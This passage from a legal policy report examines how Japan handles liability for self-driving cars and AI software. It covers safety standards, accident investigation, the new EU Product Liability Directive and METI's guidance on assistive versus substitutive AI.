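The group's main recommendation was to make the safety standards more precise. The existing rules required a self-driving system not to endanger other traffic, and a 2018 guideline added that it should cause no "reasonably foreseeable" and preventable injury. Makers could not tell from this what they actually had to do. The report proposes that regulators first describe the requirements in more detail and then, where possible, put numbers on them. They should start from four principles. A self-driving car should:

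1. obey traffic law;
2. cause no accidents as long as other road users obey it too;
3. avoid accidents as far as possible when others break it;
4. limit the harm if an accident is unavoidable.

The third principle will be hard to put into numbers. For example, a driver turning right across oncoming traffic has to allow for approaching cars that may be speeding. Japanese courts have expected drivers to allow for speeds of 10 to 40 kilometres per hour over the limit, depending on the case. Takahashi suggested that a self-driving car should always allow for 40.

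In its report, the group expects that if a car met the standards, courts would take this into account and be more likely to find that the car had no defect and that its maker was not negligent. Kozuka saw a similar safe harbour in the 2017 AI guidelines, but here the group recommended it openly. A court could still find a maker negligent if the technology or normal industry practice had moved beyond the standards. The state might also be liable if it failed to update them.

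In the taxi example, precise standards would make recourse easier if the taxi had fallen short of them and harder if it had met them. Even if it had fallen short, the insurer would still have to prove that the shortfall caused the accident. The pedestrian would get paid either way, because the company still could not show that someone else was at fault. The recommendation therefore protects makers much more than operators, and could worsen the third option's weak point. Some members also warned that makers would have little reason to build cars safer than the standards required.

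### Obeying traffic law is not enough

Ainokai, an association of bereaved families, had observed the meetings since the third one in February (*第3回議事録*, 2024). Its vice-president, Matsunaga, addressed the fifth meeting. An elderly driver had killed Matsunaga's wife and daughter in 2019 after pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Matsunaga called self-driving cars a "star of hope" because they could prevent such accidents and help people in rural areas who cannot manage without a car.

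He asked the engineers to study traffic law and build cars that follow it. The public would not accept a system in which nobody faced criminal punishment for building a car that broke the law. But he understood from the association's legal adviser that there would be no criminal liability if a car obeyed the law and still had an accident.

Takahashi explained why even obeying the law is difficult. Drivers must approach a pedestrian crossing slowly enough to stop, unless it is clear that nobody is about to cross. He showed a photograph of a crossing where a wall hid all of a pram except its front wheel. He had also secretly watched a partly automated vehicle on a test route, and it did not slow down for the crossing where he stood.

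Imai, a criminal lawyer, warned that people might wrongly conclude from such arguments that a maker who follows traffic law cannot be negligent, and said the group must not send that message. Breaking the law is important evidence of negligence, but a maker can still be negligent without breaking it. The report includes his warning in a footnote.

Kozuka also contributed to this part of the report, which contains a chart credited to him and the carmakers' association. The chart sorts accidents by whether the maker could specifically foresee them and whether the car could avoid them. In the version from the fourth meeting, the maker may be liable only if both are true. If an accident was foreseeable but unavoidable, the maker should still try to limit the harm. The chart covers criminal liability, but according to a note, negligence in civil law works similarly.

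The chart depends on what counts as foreseeable. Kozuka thought that a programmer could not foresee any particular accident, and Imai answered that courts sometimes accept quite abstract foresight. The report adds that designers, unlike drivers, have plenty of time to imagine what might go wrong. If courts expect designers to foresee almost everything, liability will depend mostly on whether the car could have avoided the accident.

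### Investigating accidents

In 2024, the body that investigated self-driving accidents was a committee at a non-profit traffic research institute. It had no power to make anyone cooperate, and in the one investigation it had completed, it could not interview some of those involved, including victims.

The group recommended that the government first consider requiring makers to help investigate serious accidents as a condition of approving their systems. In the longer term, the government should work towards an independent body, like the Japan Transport Safety Board, that would look for causes and leave others to decide who was to blame. The group also recommended collecting data on near misses so that regulators can improve the standards before somebody is hurt.

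Members disagreed about whether investigators should be able to compel evidence. Kozuka, again speaking as an ordinary member, said that the Consumer Safety Investigation Commission, on which he had served, has compulsory powers but had not used them in its first ten years because it got all its information voluntarily. He suggested that a new body could also have such powers but rely on voluntary cooperation in practice. Companies may have cooperated because they knew the commission had these powers, so its record does not show that the powers are unnecessary. Foreign technology companies, which several members worried about, might also be less willing to cooperate.

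In his closing summary, Kozuka listed compulsory powers among the questions the group had not agreed on. But eleven weeks later, in its summary of 7 August 2024, the Digital Agency called for an investigation body with legal powers and guaranteed independence.

### After the report

The group left the detailed work to the ministries. A draft timetable prepared for its last meeting listed thirteen tasks. The transport ministry was to finish its reviews of operator liability and of an independent investigation body by the end of 2025, and to make the safety standards more specific during fiscal 2025. Work on numerical standards would continue after that.

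Goto worried that the ministries would go back to treating each question separately, when the group's main achievement had been to consider them together. Kozuka agreed that somebody needed to follow up. Transport ministry slides from November 2025 show the work still divided, with the Justice Ministry responsible for criminal liability, the police for traffic rules and the transport ministry for vehicle safety, while the Digital Agency coordinated them.

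## AI software as a product: Japan, Europe and the case for common rules

People injured by a self-driving car can bring a product liability claim against its maker because the car is a physical object. But many companies sell AI only as software. Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 covers manufactured or processed movable things. In its *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), the economy ministry, METI, interprets this as excluding standalone software. The maker of a machine can still be liable for faulty software inside it.

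In July 2024, Kozuka described two further problems to the AI subgroup of the internal affairs ministry's study group on communications law. First, according to Kozuka's slides, it is hard to work out afterwards how a deep-learning system reached a decision, and therefore who should be held responsible for an accident. Second, some systems keep learning after the sale, so the buyer helps to shape them, whereas product liability law assumes that the maker finishes a product before handing it over.

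### One faulty inspection system, sold in two ways

Suppose a software company makes an AI to detect cracks in tyres, but it misses those along the inner edge. An equipment maker might build the AI into a scanner and sell the scanner to a garage, or the garage might upload photographs to the software company's website. Either way, the AI passes an old, cracked tyre, which later bursts. The tyre was sound when it was new, so its manufacturer is not liable.

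The table shows which companies would have to pay without proof of negligence if the victim can prove that the AI was defective and caused the accident.

| Victim | AI inside a scanner | AI as an online service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver injured in her own car, Japan | Scanner maker | Nobody |
| The same driver, EU | Scanner maker and software company | Software company |
| Haulage company whose lorry is wrecked, Japan | Scanner maker | Nobody |
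| The same haulage company, EU | Nobody | Nobody |

In Japan, a driver injured after an online inspection has to prove that the garage or the software company was careless. If both took proper care, she gets nothing, even though the code caused the accident. The new EU directive treats software as a product in its own right and includes cloud services, as the EU-Japan Centre for Industrial Cooperation explains in *EU 製造物責任指令* (2024).

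The haulage company is better protected in Japan, at least when the AI is inside a scanner. Under the EU rules, only individuals can claim compensation, and not for property they use solely for business. Kozuka therefore calls the EU directive consumer law and points out that companies can sue each other under the Japanese Act.

### What the EU changed

The directive replaces one from 1985, which left it unclear whether software was a product. According to Kozuka, the disagreement arose partly because the German text referred to a movable *Sache*, a physical thing, while the English word "movables" could include intangible things.

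His slides describe a draft of the directive. The EU adopted the final version in October 2024 and kept the main changes. According to the law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates Its Product Liability Regime* (2025), EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market from that date.

The directive covers software and also extends the period for which a maker is responsible. Courts traditionally asked whether a product was safe when the maker handed it over. Under the new rules, a maker is also responsible for updates under its control, even if another company wrote them, and for failing to provide an update needed for safety. If the tyre scanner had worked well until a bad update, the driver would have a much stronger claim in Europe than in Japan. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

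Other changes help victims with evidence. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose what is necessary and proportionate. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant disobeys that order;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules;
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

It presumes causation if the defect typically causes that kind of damage. It also has a rule for cases where technical or scientific complexity makes proof extremely difficult. In the draft that Kozuka described, the victim in such cases had to show only that the product contributed to the damage and that a defect or a causal link was likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

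The directive also gives victims more companies to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can claim from its importer or authorised representative, or failing those, from the company that stores and ships the goods. A seller can be liable if it does not name its supplier within a month, and similar rules apply to online platforms. Kozuka wondered whether this was a real extension of liability to sellers or a lukewarm measure that kept liability mainly on the manufacturer. Such rules would be a real gain for victims in Japan. At a December 2025 hearing of the Consumer Commission (2025), the government's consumer advisory body, Tsuneo Matsumoto, an emeritus professor at Hitotsubashi University, mentioned a Japanese customer who had bought a product from a Chinese seller, sued the platform and lost completely.

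### Does opacity justify easier proof?

Tomomi Otsuka of Osaka University responded to Kozuka's presentation with a page of comments, *小塚報告「AI製品に対応したEUの製造物責任ディレクティヴ改正」に対する若干のコメント* (2024). Otsuka asks what justifies making a manufacturer pay unless it can disprove a defect, and whether AI's "black box problem" is a good enough reason.

Victims had trouble proving defects long before AI. Masato Nakamura, a lawyer who represents them, told the Consumer Commission about a Lancia Delta that started smoking a month after its owner bought it, lost its steering and hit a pole. A repairer found metal fragments in the oil pan, but the trial court rejected the claim. The lawyers then paid 1.1 million yen to have the engine opened and found that oil had not been reaching the moving parts. The appeal court indicated that it disagreed with the trial court, and the case settled.

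Nakamura's example supports making proof easier for victims in general, but it weakens the argument that AI needs special treatment, because the engine was also a black box to the car's owner. With AI, however, even the maker may be unable to explain the failure.

This matters more for some presumptions than for others. A company that hides evidence or breaks safety rules has done something wrong, so a court can presume a defect without relying on the opacity of AI. The presumption based on complexity is harder to defend, because a careful and cooperative maker could lose just for having a system nobody understands. The best defence is that somebody has to bear the uncertainty, and the maker chose the technology, can test it thousands of times and can include the cost of accidents in its price, while the driver can do none of this. That argument is less convincing for a tiny software firm,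 which would need affordable insurance.

Three months earlier, in the self-driving car group, Kozuka had opposed a broad shift in the burden of proof but wanted evidence to be easier to obtain. The directive's disclosure orders fit that position well, but its presumption based on complexity goes further. Some critics want more help for victims. De Boiscuille, in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, considers the reform an update of an old regime and thinks it only partly deals with the problem of evidence.

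### When is an AI defective?

Kozuka's last slide is about a question that he thinks the directive leaves open, which is what counts as a defect in an AI system. The directive refers to the safety that the public expects. He suggests two ways to apply this:

1. An AI is defective if it makes a mistake that an average person would not have made.
2. An AI is defective if it is less safe overall than people doing the same task. (The slide literally refers to a lower "risk", but this must be what he means.)

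Mechanics might miss 10 of every 1,000 cracked tyres and the AI only 2, one of which has a crack that any mechanic would have seen. If that tyre bursts and injures the driver, the AI is defective under the first test but not under the second. Kozuka compares accepting the second test to the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Under that test, the driver would get no compensation because the AI had protected other people.

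The first test would not necessarily discourage garages from using a system that is five times better than their staff. The maker would pay only for mistakes that an average person would have avoided, and a garage that relies on mechanics already has to pay when they carelessly miss a crack. The cost of liability could therefore fall when the AI takes over.

Otsuka asks whether an AI should escape being called defective if it is better than an average person, or whether courts should compare it with how good it ought to have been. The second approach would give makers a reason to keep improving systems that already outperform people, but it would be harder to apply. Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a court would have to decide how good the AI could reasonably have been, which is close to asking whether the maker was negligent. According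 to Matsumoto, American law has already moved in this direction for faulty designs and warnings.

Otsuka also asks whether an AI is defective if it treats people with certain characteristics unfairly. The directive does not help a job applicant whom an AI unfairly rejects, because it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault claims easier to prove in such cases, but withdrew it. Matsumoto attributed the withdrawal to a fear that regulating AI would leave Europe behind.

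### AI that assists and AI that people rely on

Japan has so far tried to clarify its existing law. METI set up a study group on civil liability for AI, which produced the April 2026 guide. The guide creates no new rules and does not bind the courts. Kozuka is not on the attendance list in the summary of the study group's first meeting in August 2025.

METI's guide distinguishes two kinds of AI. "Assistive/supportive" AI helps a person who makes the final decision, and METI puts most current AI in this group. "Dependable/substitutive" AI decides in place of a person, at least for part of the task.

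If a mechanic is supposed to check every tyre after the AI does, the system is assistive. The garage is liable if the mechanic was careless, and using the AI does not change the standard of care. The software company will not normally be negligent if it clearly explained what the AI could not do, but it may also have to build in safeguards if users cannot easily foresee or control the risk.

METI relies partly on a 2018 judgment of the Fukushima District Court. A driver had followed a navigation system down a narrow road, where branches scratched the car. The court held that the driver should have judged the road independently and that the navigation system had not legally caused the damage. It rejected both the negligence and product liability claims. The injured driver in the tyre example could therefore lose even against the scanner's maker if a mechanic was supposed to check the result.

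This is close to the outcome Kozuka criticised in 2018, when he worried that a developer could explain its system and leave the user with all the risk. It is reasonable if the mechanic has time to look at the tyre, but much less so if the mechanic has to approve 300 results an hour. Sellers may also be tempted to call their products assistive to avoid liability.

If the AI decides alone, there is no human decision for a court to examine. METI takes a solution from two Supreme Court cases about people who used other customers' cards or passbooks to withdraw money from cash machines. No bank employee had approved the withdrawals, so the Court considered whether the bank had taken care over the system as a whole. A court could similarly ask whether the garage had organised its inspections sensibly, for example by having mechanics recheck a sample of tyres.

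Companies can also cite the government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. METI expects following them to count in a company's favour if an unusual risk was hard to foresee, though compliance does not settle whether the company was negligent. This is a weak version of the safe harbour that Kozuka suspected lay behind the 2017 draft.

### Why Japan has not simply added software

Matsumoto and Nakamura asked the Consumer Commission to support changing the Act. Extending the Act to software would be harder in Japan than in Europe because the Japanese Act also covers business losses. A supplier of software with a security flaw might have to pay for everything its corporate customers lost in a cyberattack. Matsumoto therefore suggested limiting the new digital rules to harm suffered by individuals. The driver in the example could then claim against the online service, but the haulage company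 could not.

A member of the commission expected businesses to resist wider liability, and asked whether insurance or state support eased the burden in Europe. Matsumoto did not know the details for each country, but recalled that when the Act was passed, people in Japan had predicted a flood of lawsuits that never came. Companies instead wrote better instructions and reviewed their designs. This is encouraging, but not strong evidence that a tougher law would be harmless. If Nakamura is right, there may have been few lawsuits partly because victims could not prove their cases.

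### Should countries agree on common rules?

Japanese companies that sell AI in Europe will have to deal with the directive whatever Japan does. Kozuka explains in his slides that the applicable law may be that of the country where the victim lives, bought the product or suffered the damage, as long as the product was on sale there. A software company that followed Japan's guidelines could cite this in its defence in Tokyo, but a court in Paris might give it no weight. This is the practical case for the international safe harbour that Kozuka called for in 2018.

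Japan has usually been reactive in unifying laws, and if it remains so, it may end up adopting rules that others wrote. In *AI 製品に対応したEU の製造物責任ディレクティヴ改正*, the article version of his presentation, Kozuka (2024) expects that the EU proposals could influence other countries, an influence known as the Brussels effect. But he warns lawmakers elsewhere not to assume that the EU found the best balance between compensating victims and developing AI. EU politics partly shaped the proposals, since product liability was already harmonised there while general liability law still differed between member states.

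Kozuka's recent work with UNIDROIT has focused more on avatars, the digital stand-ins through which people act online, than on liability for AI. In his closing remarks at a symposium in Japan in September 2024, he called for more research on adapting private law to digital change (UNIDROIT, 2024). In June 2025 he presented the background of the avatar project at a conference in Rome (UNIDROIT, 2025). Neither account mentions a proposal from him for a treaty or model law on AI liability. His article *The avatar law and (cyber) transnational contracts* (2024) describes several existing areas of law that could be adapted for avatars, including the law of agency, and leaves the choice to lawmakers.

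There are good reasons not to harmonise AI liability yet. *The Economic Implications of Uniformity in Law* (Kozuka 2007) begins with Zitelmann's 1888 argument that national laws would converge because civilised nations shared, or would come to share, the same policy goals. Japan and the EU do not fully share the same goals on product liability, since only Japan's Act protects businesses. Countries could agree on the word "defect" without agreeing on either of Kozuka's two tests, and their courts would then reach different results under the same text. If they agreed on a test now, a mistake would be hard to correct because every country would have to agree again. Separate national rules at least let countries see which ones work.

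It would be easier to start with common rules on the records that AI developers must keep. An injured driver needs those records however her country defines a defect.
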